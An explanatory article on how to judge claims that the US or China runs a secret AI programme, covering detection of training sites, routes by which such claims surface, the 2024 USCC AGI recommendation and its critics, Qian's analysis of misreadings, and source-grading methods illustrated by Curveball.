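# Claims about rivals' secret AI programmes: judging leaked evidence and understanding alarm

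## What counts as a claim about a secret AI programme

A claim about a secret AI programme is an assertion that a government or company is hiding an artificial intelligence (AI) project from its rivals. The owner may be hiding that the project exists, how large it is, or how well it has worked. Most recent claims of this sort concern the United States and China, and each side suspects the other.

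In an invented case, a Washington newspaper receives a two-page memo in Chinese in October 2026, dated August and on the letterhead of a provincial industry office. The writer states that an unnamed company has installed computing power equal to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a disused aluminium smelter. He writes that the company has been training a model there since the spring, and that the model "should surpass all foreign systems" by the end of the year. He ends by mentioning that the armed forces have shown interest. The man who passed on the memo says he worked for the contractor that installed the cooling. A former American official tells the paper anonymously that the memo fits what he has been hearing. Beijing denies all of it. The next morning's headline is "China hides AGI project in old smelter".

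AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, a system at least as good as people at nearly all mental work, though definitions vary. The term does not appear in the memo. The memo also contains no evidence of a capability, meaning something an AI system can do when tested. The writer describes only a building, some chips and an expectation. Such substitutions are common. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many American beliefs about a Chinese advantage in AI mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for capabilities.

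### What an owner can hide

A finished model is the simplest thing to hide. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's parameters or weights, and whoever holds the file decides who may use it. An open-weight model is one whose owner publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. Other owners let the public send questions to a model but keep the file, and some keep the model entirely to themselves. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) draws attention to models that laboratories use for privileged internal work, such as AI research, producing training data and maintaining core systems. A laboratory can benefit from such a model for months before any outsider has tried it. Even the owner may not know the model well. The public learns what a released model can do at about the time of release, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025)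 reports that it is unclear whether companies assess internal models in the same way.

A computing site is harder to hide because it is a building that uses a lot of electricity. Analysts measure such sites in H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the computing power of different AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, rates hiding a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult, though not impossible.

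A training method needs no building. It is knowledge held by a small group, and it changes how much a laboratory gets out of its compute, the computing power used to train or run models. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that rivalled the best American ones and said it had cost $6 million to train, while American companies were spending tens of millions. Anyone could test the model, but the training cost was the company's own figure.

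A military may use a model that is not secret. An army can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines without telling the maker. The Cipher Brief, citing a Washington think tank, reports that DeepSeek's technology has become part of the Chinese army's effort to modernise its medical services. The American company Anthropic makes a version of its Claude model for security agencies, and such models typically run on secure servers with no connection to the public internet. In July 2025, Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*, saw a "huge gap" in American understanding of how far China had adopted DeepSeek for military and intelligence work.

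The last item is help from a rival. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Beijing rejected the charge and replied that many AI companies use distillation. The technique is standard, and the dispute is about unauthorised access. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that America's larger stock of compute should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets China close about half of that gap. If so, a laboratory that hides its distillation is hiding dependence and would look weaker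 if the truth came out, contrary to the usual alarm about secret programmes.

### Why training is harder to hide than running

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. To make one, a developer first trains a network of artificial neurons to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the internet, adjusting its weights slightly after each attempt (pre-training). The developer then trains the model on more specialised examples and graded tasks (post-training).

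Chips are the scarcest input. More compute has reliably produced better models over the past decade, and in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that spare power does not make up for missing chips. She also finds that laboratories in both countries pre-train on largely the same web pages but differ in the specialised material they use for post-training. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, so a small staff is poor evidence that a laboratory is doing nothing serious.

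Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one at the frontier. The owner copies the weights onto enough chips to hold them, perhaps a single rack, and starts sending questions. The work fits into an ordinary data centre alongside other customers' jobs. Frontier training ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips repeatedly calculate and exchange results in step, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites an experiment in which Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables to distinguish training from running a model, and from work unrelated to AI, with 97% accuracy. The pattern is harder to detect at the meter of a whole facility, and other machinery with a regular cycle can set off a false alarm. A determined operator can also disguise the pattern, so the practical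 question is how much the operator must give up to do so.

A hidden AI programme is easiest to detect during training. After that, there may be little left to find except the model file and the people who know about it. The programme becomes easier to detect again if the owner runs many thousands of copies at once.

### How claims surface

Claims reach the public by a few routes, which differ greatly in how much an outsider can check without the claimant's help.

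- Leaked documents, such as the smelter memo. An outsider can compare the letterhead, layout and official vocabulary with genuine papers from the same office, and can look up every place, date and quantity. Authenticity settles only that an official wrote the document. He may have been misinformed, or angling for a budget.

- Unnamed officials. There is little to check here beyond whether the reporter explains how the official knows, whether other outlets have sources of their own, and whether the official's department gains from the story.

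- Intercepted communications. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that eavesdroppers looking for secret compute would concentrate on developers, data centres and chip producers. Agencies rarely publish the intercept itself, so the public has to judge a summary by the agency's record and by whether allied services agree. Access may also be thinner than people assume: in 2025 Mark Warner, vice-chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, described American penetration of Chinese technology companies as quite low, the Hindustan Times article reports.

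- Defectors and whistleblowers. Outsiders can often confirm that the person held the job, when, and what the job gave access to. A man who fitted cooling can speak about pipes and heat, and hardly at all about what a model can do. Insiders do talk, however. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) named leaks of milestones by staff as one of the pressures against secrecy.

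- Procurement records, meaning tenders, customs entries, invoices and applications for grid connections. Data centres contain many specialised parts besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists suppliers' statements and documents among the ways to find undeclared ones. An outsider can check whether quantities and delivery dates fit the story. A purchase does not show what the buyer did with the goods.

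- Satellite images. Anyone can buy commercial pictures and compare them over time, and infrared images can reveal waste heat. The same study warns that outside methods would struggle with sites under water, or with other hidden sites whose operators keep strict security.

- Stealth models, which somebody offers to the public without naming the maker. These are unusually open to checking, because anyone can put questions to the model and score the answers. Who made it remains a guess, based on style and characteristic mistakes, until a company owns up.

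- Statements by companies. If a company boasts of a model that it has released, testers can see for themselves. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their tests, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), included how often it could turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Accusations against a competitor are another matter, since the accuser usually holds the only copy of the evidence and has a commercial interest in the verdict.

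Pictures and invoices are evidence of whether a site exists, but people can only learn what a model can do by using it. Satellite images of the smelter could show whether the halls give off heat, but no number of images could show that the model surpasses all foreign systems.

### What the public record shows, and where it stops

In late 2026 American companies lead the public rankings, while China has the best open-weight model. The most recent measured gap is 18 points on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of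 four to 14. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that lag, on cyber skills alone, for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a gap of only 3%, as reported in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But it used a single benchmark, on which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, and a percentage of a test score does not convert into months. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by September, The Korea Times noted.

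All these figures describe models that outsiders can use, but laboratories in both countries also have unreleased ones. ChinaTalk adds two months, its writer's own estimate, to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, whereas Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec, however, told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not public and that the true gap could be smaller or larger than it looks.

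Both sides have recently become more guarded. Anthropic has given its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship without the weights, and that China's commerce ministry has drafted rules that could restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" models. In December DeepSeek published a framework with conditions for future releases, including limits on opening its weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Withholding weights removes one way of checking a model, but it does not hide the model itself.

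Safety is the stated reason for withholding many of these models, but a rival cannot easily tell caution from concealment. Chinese testers, for example, cannot measure the American model Mythos Preview. Laboratories may withhold more models in future. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports that, of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. A public ranking therefore shows each country's minimum capability, and a claim about a hidden programme is a claim about how far a country exceeds that minimum.

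### The order of steps

The order matters because a probability is useless until it is clear which claim it refers to. Someone judging the smelter memo, or a real claim like it, can follow these steps.

1. Separate what the claim asserts: a site, a training run, a capability or a military use.
2. Trace each assertion to its source and grade the source, watching for circular reporting, in which several reports look independent but go back to one origin.
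3. Check whether the owner could have hidden such a programme, given the chips, power and people it would need.
4. Compare the claim with past alarms and past misses, to get a base rate, which is how often claims of that kind have proved true.
5. Adjust the base rate with the evidence at hand. The tool for this is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.
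6. Look at how the claim has grown in the retelling, and whether anyone has engaged in threat inflation, presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports.
7. Decide what to disclose and what to do while doubt remains.

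## Separating what the claim asserts

A claim about a hidden programme usually combines five assertions: that the programme exists, that it has a certain size, that it has reached a certain capability, that the state directs it, and that it serves a certain aim. In the invented smelter story, an editor added the last two by putting "China" and "AGI" in the headline. "China" turned an unnamed company's project into a state one, and "AGI" gave it an aim.

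Each part of the claim needs its own kind of evidence. People who argue about rivals often have good evidence for one part and use it to support another.

| Part | What would support it | What people often offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A located site, a running model, staff who worked on it | A plan or a budget line |
| Size | Chip counts, power use, delivery records | National totals for electricity or investment |
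| Capability | Tests of the model itself | Chips, spending, the maker's forecasts |
| State direction | Orders, contracts, official control over chips, staff or release | Subsidies, or the owner's nationality |
| Aim | Internal instructions, and what the owner gives up to follow them | Speeches, slogans, one employee's opinions |

A claim that asserts all five is true only if every part is true, so each added detail makes the story less likely to be true in full, even though it also makes it more vivid. Suppose a reader gives existence an 80% chance, and gives each further part an 80% chance if the ones before it hold. The whole claim then has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

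### The commission's recommendation and its evidence

The claim that China is racing to AGI under state direction is worth breaking into parts because an official body has acted on a similar claim. In November 2024, the first technology recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) sets out two steps. Congress would give the executive branch the authority and money for broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which gives a project priority for materials.

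One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, then told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Talk of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" goes back to at least 2017, but Helberg spoke as a member of an official body that had just published hundreds of pages on China. He asserted an aim (AGI) and an intense effort (racing), but he didn't specify whether "China" meant the government or some companies in the country, so his statement doesn't establish whether the state is directing the effort.

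The commission's evidence on AI mostly concerns ambitions and resources. In 2017 China's State Council adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. By one estimate, state-led investment in semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014, and a new fund had raised another $47.5 billion. Government departments wanted to raise the country's total computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. The commissioners come closest to asserting state direction when they remark that China is pursuing "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to develop advanced models.

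The same chapter puts the United States ahead in capability and size. The commissioners found America led in models, total compute, cloud computing and advanced chips, and described China's results in AI as mixed. They cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. They also quoted two analysts, Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer, who thought Chinese companies were largely unable to buy advanced chips in the quantities American companies were using. In the press, Snider (2024) summed up the commission's view more simply in *The New Cold War*, as China catching up in AI capabilities.

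### Lovely's criticism and the replies

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, objected on the day the commission reported, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He pointed out that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections recommending that America race to build it, and he found nothing in it to support Helberg's sentence. He argued that wanting to lead the world in AI is different from deliberately trying to build AGI. The 2017 plan, for example, sets a target of one trillion yuan for the AI industry in 2030, which Lovely considered normal industrial growth. He left open the possibility that China was rushing to AGI, but asked why the commission had not put solid evidence in the report if it had any.

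Lovely also listed technical errors, such as a reference to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These matter more for judging the commission's care than for judging China. His complaint about the definition of AGI is more important. The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then adds in the same sentence that they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. Those are different thresholds, and nobody can check whether a rival is racing to build AGI without knowing which one the commission means.

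One reader objected that a public plan from 2017 is a poor guide to what a government privately wants years later, when almost everyone has changed their mind about AI. Lovely, who posts on the forum LessWrong as garrison, accepted that the plan was not the best evidence of China's intentions. But he thought the commission's failure to find any support for the claim was fairly convincing evidence against it.

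How convincing Lovely's argument is depends on where the commission looked. Its chapter draws on a hearing in February 2024, consultations with experts, and open-source research. A national mobilisation on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with reassigned companies and redirected chips, would probably leave traces in such material, so the absence of traces is strong evidence against an open race. It is weak evidence against a small classified project, which might leave none.

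The commissioners had a different defence. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that America should assume China's progress could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought. People buy insurance on similar reasoning, and it may be a sound basis for policy. But Kuiken's advice is not evidence that China has a secret AGI project, because it would be the same whether or not the project existed.

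DeepSeek's success in early 2025 reopened the quarrel. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on LessWrong, accused the forum's members of confidently underestimating China and never admitting it. Lovely replied in the comments that DeepSeek was not evidence that "China" was racing to AGI. He added that the United States was not racing either, though some American companies were, with varying government support. He thought, however, that DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI. The post's author answered that China had obviously caught up, whether or not it had a centralised strategy.

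The author and Lovely were arguing about different parts of the claim. The author had evidence of capability, and Lovely was asking for evidence of state direction. Another participant asked what would show that Chinese laboratories want AGI, as opposed to useful AI that keeps pace with the West. The author replied that the laboratories' models were open and on a par with the best American ones, which is again evidence of capability rather than aims.

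When pressed to say what would change his mind, Lovely said that a state is racing when it takes a dramatic step, such as consolidating large amounts of compute in projects it owns or contracts. He took his example from the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which almost half of China's AI compute is used by one collective and over 80% of new chips go to a single protected zone. The test is useful because it relies on something observable, but it would miss a state that steered private laboratories by other means, such as deciding which models they may release.

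### The case for a state race

Chinese AI companies say they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, named AGI as the company's goal in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk in June 2026 that China would have a model equal to Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year. Liang's statement is evidence of his company's aim, while Tang's is a forecast of capability by someone with a product to sell.

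Employees talk about a race too. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. Liu expects AI to match his own work within a year. He carries on because other companies' models would advance without him, which he says leaves him "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially does not want Anthropic to control AGI. His post is good evidence that some people inside a leading Chinese laboratory take AGI seriously and see themselves as competing for it. But the pressure he describes comes from other companies, and he mentions no government instruction. DeepSeek has neither endorsed the post nor asked him to take it down.

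State support is large and well documented. Besides the chip funds, the USCC reports an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that about 60% of all finance in China's science and technology sector comes from government-related sources. In 2023 the Party set up a central commission to make decisions on science and technology. These facts support the part of the claim about size, since they show where money for a big programme could come from and that the state has the means to direct one. They don't show whether the state uses those resources for AGI. Much of the money is also scattered. The USCC lists a dozen cities and three provinces that subsidise their own chip firms, which looks more like local rivalry than a single plan.

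The 15th Five-Year Plan comes closer to state direction. According to Osaji's *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (2026), the plan centralises control over where companies build data centres. A government that chooses the sites partly controls the most visible input to frontier training and could favour one project over others. Osaji, however, interprets the measure as a step towards cheaper training, so that China can offer the world inexpensive open-weight models. The plan's text therefore supports the claim that the state directs infrastructure, but leaves room for disagreement about the aim.

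The strongest argument for the assertion concerns what the government might do with a very capable model once a company has built it. In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* described three possible futures for the first Chinese Mythos-level model. In the most secretive, the developer gives the real model to ministries and the armed forces and releases a weakened version to the public. Four ChinaTalk writers put the probability of this outcome at 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. Irene Zhang, who gave the highest figure, cited as precedent China's highly classified early nuclear, missile and satellite work, and the secret cities it built under Mao for its defence industry in the remote west. Reuters had also reported that Beijing was considering whether to bar future powerful models from public release.

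The scenario is fiction, and the spread of the estimates shows how little evidence even specialists have. The scenario also supports a narrower claim than Helberg's. In it, a private company trains the model for its own reasons, and the state takes control afterwards. The ministries want hacking tools and security, not AGI. Finding such a model inside a Chinese ministry would prove that it existed, that it was capable and that the state had taken control of it after training, but would not be evidence that the state was racing to build AGI.

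### The case against

Chinese policy documents mostly describe goals other than AGI. When Premier Li Qiang announced the "AI+" initiative in 2024, he spoke of developing the digital industry, transforming traditional industries and bringing digital technology into the "real economy". The passage the USCC quotes does not mention AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's policy priorities. These sources are fair evidence of the state's declared aim but poor evidence about a secret one, because a government would leave a classified project out of a public plan.

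The state's attitude to openness is also hard to reconcile with a single secret effort. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that countries must encourage open source, and Chinese laboratories have continued to publish weights that any rival can download. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading that line of the speech alone, because Xi's next point was that AI must remain secure and controllable, and Chinese regulation places equal emphasis on development and security. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. If officials were already running the country's leading laboratories as one programme, they would have decided, at least for those laboratories, whether to give the results away.

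Lovely's test gives a clearer result. There is no public sign that China has gathered a large share of its compute in one state project. Since 2021 it has been building a national network to link data centres and share their capacity, but the network is meant for many kinds of users and applications. Recent shortages also suggest that the leading companies are having to find their own computing capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that data centres elsewhere in Asia have been renting capacity to Chinese customers, and that Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, allegedly postponed releases after American rules made advanced chips harder to obtain. A government that had pooled its best chips for a race to AGI would presumably have supplied one of its strongest laboratories. Officials may already have taken the chips for something secret, but nobody has produced evidence of that, and the new American rules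 explain the delay well enough.

Comparisons of spending and other resources also suggest that any Chinese programme is limited in size, and make an undetected lead in capability less likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American compute at ten times China's and finds no Chinese equivalent to the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are putting into data centres. The security company Recorded Future (2025) compared funding, talent, regulation, compute, models and the spread of the technology, and judged China unlikely to take a sustained lead over the United States by 2030. These comparisons have little bearing on whether China is aiming for AGI, because a poorer competitor can want it just as much and can try to reach it by following closely. ChinaTalk's analysis of an American slowdown compares Chinese laboratories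 to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, who keeps up with far less effort.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made the boldest denial in a comment that Lovely reprinted: "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project. There is no race." He was summarising a podcast by Steve Hsu, who had been meeting investors, researchers and officials in Beijing and Shanghai. Gwern concluded that the Chinese felt they could leave the spending to Americans and catch up a few years later. Hsu's own claims were milder, as he spoke of "quiet confidence" that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI, and of national plans to build the data centres and chips to keep up. Gwern thus denied a state effort that Hsu had partly affirmed. Neither man claimed to have seen a state AGI project.

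"China is racing to AGI" is a reasonable description of some Chinese laboratories, but it is unproven as a description of the Chinese government. Leading Chinese companies are trying to build AGI and remain within months of the American frontier. The Chinese state funds AI heavily and increasingly decides where data centres are built, but no public evidence shows that it directs those companies towards AGI or runs its own AGI project.

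The same distinction applies to Chinese suspicions of America. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Chinese industry speakers believe American firms probably have more advanced internal systems and may be running research they will never disclose. They infer this from America's compute and capital. They are right that American laboratories have unreleased models, but they can only guess how capable those models are. Their suspicion is also about companies. They would need evidence of government orders or control to claim that the American state has a secret programme, just as Helberg would to make that claim about China.

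### Three confusions

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, has tried to explain why the belief that China is winning persists when so many tests show China behind. In December 2026 Qian examined six popular arguments for a Chinese advantage and found the same three errors in them. People mistake an ambition for an achievement, a resource for a capability, or an example for the whole. In terms of the five parts, the first error is treating an aim as proof of capability, the second is treating size as proof of capability, and the third is treating the existence of one case as proof of size.

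A reader who treats a central policy document as a report on what has happened mistakes ambition for achievement. For example, China calls data a strategic national asset, and outsiders conclude that it has an advantage in data. Qian replies that China's specialised training data industry is at a very early stage compared with the American one, and that Chinese laboratories still buy such data.

People can also confuse resources with capabilities when they assess a country's data. China has an enormous population online, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and large platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers and have little reason to share data with one another. Raw text also matters less than it used to. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 67% in early 2024 to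 a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training rose from 5% to 55%. China's large electricity total can be misleading in the same way, because industry uses almost two-thirds of it.

Qian uses talent to illustrate the mistake of treating a few examples as the whole. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Newspapers, however, like stories about star researchers who return to China, such as Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, now chief AI scientist at Tencent. Qian adds that leading Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of American salaries and that their shortage of compute leaves researchers less freedom to try new ideas.

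### Procurement notices and patents

Qian's errors are easy to make with military documents. When an army wants a product, it may publish a notice inviting companies to bid. A Chinese army unit might, for example, advertise for software that uses a language model to draft battle plans, with delivery in 90 days. The notice would be good evidence that the unit wants such software and has money for it, but not that any supplier can make it work. It would even be some evidence that the unit does not have the software yet, since buyers rarely advertise for things they already own.

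Later procurement documents are better evidence of capability. An award notice shows that a company took the job, though it may have won it with optimistic promises. A record of acceptance tests is evidence of performance if it gives the conditions and the scores. A second, larger order from the same unit suggests that the first delivery was useful, because the unit had already tried it. An analyst who finds only the original invitation should enter it under aim and leave capability blank.

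One notice is also weak evidence about a whole army, because the unit may be running a trial that other units have never heard of. Counting notices helps a bit, but ten units may ask for similar software because of one fashionable phrase in a directive from above. Armed forces also tend to keep their most sensitive purchases out of public view, so a reader who relies on published notices can overestimate routine uses and miss a secret programme altogether.

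Patents have a different weakness. An examiner asks mainly whether an idea is new and not obvious, so a company can patent a system for guiding drones without showing that it would survive jamming, or even that it has been built. The Chinese state has also rewarded filing itself. A national programme of 2006 set targets for patents and academic papers to reach by 2020, so part of the later growth reflects institutions' efforts to meet those targets. The USCC observes that China still has trouble turning its growing output of research and patents into major innovations.

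The years after 2018 were a rough test of patents as a guide to AI capability. In 2018 the South China Morning Post credited China with an edge in AI papers, patents and funding. Four years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which, according to the USCC, took China's AI industry by surprise and demonstrated a clear American advantage. Ranking the two countries by patents in 2018 would have given the wrong answer about which would build the most important product of the next few years. But a series of filings by the same military institute still shows what its engineers are working on and with whom, and may name the chips or models they use.

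### Where Qian's argument is weak

Qian herself reasons from resources when she argues that China cannot catch up without advanced chips. This is partly legitimate, because a shortage of something essential can rule out a result, even if having plenty of it would not guarantee that result. But the argument depends on estimating the shortage accurately. Zhang points out in the ChinaTalk scenarios that nobody has a high-confidence figure for China's total AI compute, since a satellite picture of a data centre does not show which chips are inside or how heavily the owner uses them. DeepSeek's rise is another reason for caution, because the company rose with a small staff, which Qian counts as a sign of Chinese weakness.

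Her warning about examples applies to claims about general trends, since a few returning stars do not prove a general movement of talent to China. It does not apply to the claim that a state has a secret AGI project, which concerns one case and could be proved by a single verified example. Her talent figures also start with people who were already at American institutions in 2019, so they miss researchers who trained in China and never left, and these researchers are often credited with DeepSeek's success.

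Ambitions deserve more weight than Qian gives them when the period is long. China set out to build an atomic bomb and tested one in 1964. By April 2024, it had met or exceeded 86% of the market targets in its 2015 manufacturing plan, according to a South China Morning Post count that the USCC repeats. Qian asks whether America could slow its AI development for a limited time without losing its lead, and a stated ambition changes little over months. Over ten years, a stated goal with steady funding is a reason to think success more likely, though not proof of it.

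She also relies on evaluations of models that outsiders can use, which cannot show what a ministry or a laboratory might be keeping back. She says the belief persists because people who are anxious about losing to China seize on evidence that confirms their fear. That may well be true of many people in Washington, but it would be just as true if one of the programmes they feared were real.

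## Tracing and grading the source

Every part of a claim originates with someone who did not get it from anyone else, such as a person who saw the machines, an engineer who kept a log, or an official who wrote a memo. People who repeat the claim, however eminent or sincere, add no support for it unless they have evidence of their own. To work back from a headline, a reader can find the first source, ask how that source could know and what it gains, check whether other reports are independent, and authenticate any documents.

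### From the headline to the first source

The provincial official who wrote the memo is the apparent source of the smelter story, but he probably never counted any chips. If he copied the figure of 100,000 H100-equivalents from the company's application for a grid connection, the company is the first source, and it had a reason to ask for more power than it needed. The forecast that the model would surpass all foreign systems must also have come from the company, because an industry office has no means of testing a model.

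The company may want cheap electricity, the office may want a grant from Beijing, and the man with the memo may want a visa. The story could still be true. People with good access nearly always have a stake in the subject, so dismissing them all would leave few sources. It helps more to ask whether the person would have made the same statement if it were false. The company would probably boast of beating its foreign rivals either way, so the boast is weak evidence, whereas an admission that half the chips had failed would be stronger.

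The former American official told the newspaper that the memo fitted what he had been hearing. If he had been hearing it from the same cooling contractor, the newspaper had counted one source twice, which is known as circular reporting. The second report should then barely change a reader's estimate of whether the claim is true. The reporter can test for this by asking the official when he first heard the story, from whom, and whether he knows anything that is not in the memo. Shared mistakes are also a clue, since two accounts that misspell a town in the same way probably come from the same source.

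Authenticating a document starts with finding out who has held the file and whether each holder can explain how they got it. The next step is to compare it with genuine papers from the same office. The best sign of authenticity is a detail that a forger could not have known at the time and that later proved right. Style is a weaker sign than it used to be, because a language model can imitate official Chinese in seconds. A forger can also slip one false page into a bundle of genuine ones, so the page that supports the headline claim needs its own check.

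### NATO's letters and numbers

NATO intelligence services record such judgements by giving each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. This two-part grade is often called the Admiralty code, after its origin in British naval intelligence.

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
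| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mostly on the source's record, and the number on how well the report fits other information. Analysts should choose them separately, because a habitual liar can supply a report that others confirm (E1) and a trusted agent can pass on an improbable rumour (A5). F and 6 mean only that the analyst has no basis for a judgement, so they don't rank below E and 5. A 1 requires confirmation from an independent source, so an analyst who mistakes a repetition of the same report for confirmation can give a 1 to a report that should get a 3.

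The smelter memo would get an F, because nobody knows the writer's record. The claim about the site would get a 3, or a 2 if satellite pictures show that the halls are hot. The claim that the model is superior would get a 6.

Studies suggest that analysts apply the system poorly. In 1968, Baker, McKendry and Mace examined ratings for the US Army and found that about 87% were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, so the analysts were in effect making one judgement and writing it down twice. Samet reported in 1975 that Army intelligence officers attached widely differing probabilities to the same grade. Irwin and Mandel, two Canadian defence researchers, reviewed the method in 2019 and criticised its vague criteria and its definitions, which vary between organisations. A report also gets a better number if it agrees with what a service already believes, so a true but surprising report starts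 with a low grade.

An outsider can still use the grades as a checklist and write the reason next to each one. Each assertion needs its own grade, because a source can be good on one point and useless on another.

### How Curveball passed review

"Curveball" was the code name of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks, and that he had worked on them. The Germans passed summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports based on his claims between January 2000 and September 2001. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the trucks to the UN Security Council and cited an eyewitness. The CIA concluded in 2004 that Curveball had made the story up. In 2011 he told The Guardian that he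 had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 on how his claims had come to be accepted. The office that distributed his reports saw its job as passing them on and did not try to establish whether he was truthful. The Germans refused to let the Americans question him, so American analysts worked from summaries of what he had said. His technical detail impressed them, though an engineer can supply such detail even about something that doesn't exist. Satellite pictures showed a wall where he had said trucks drove in and out, but analysts explained the wall as possible Iraqi deception.

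The claim about mobile laboratories also had less corroboration than the public heard. Powell cited four sources, but one was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had declared a fabricator in May 2002. Nobody had attached that warning to his earlier report.

On the evidence they had, the analysts should have graded Curveball about F3, because they could not judge his record and his story was possible but not independently confirmed. A hundred reports from him still counted as one source. Analysts could make the same ordinary errors with a single engineer who left a Chinese laboratory with a grievance and could recall the names of chips.

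### Altman's claim of 2017

An early known source of talk about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" is a claim attributed to Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that he had told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched such a project. According to the summary of the magazine's account in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), Altman was seeking government funding for OpenAI, the intelligence agencies found no evidence of the programme, and one official called the story a "sales pitch".

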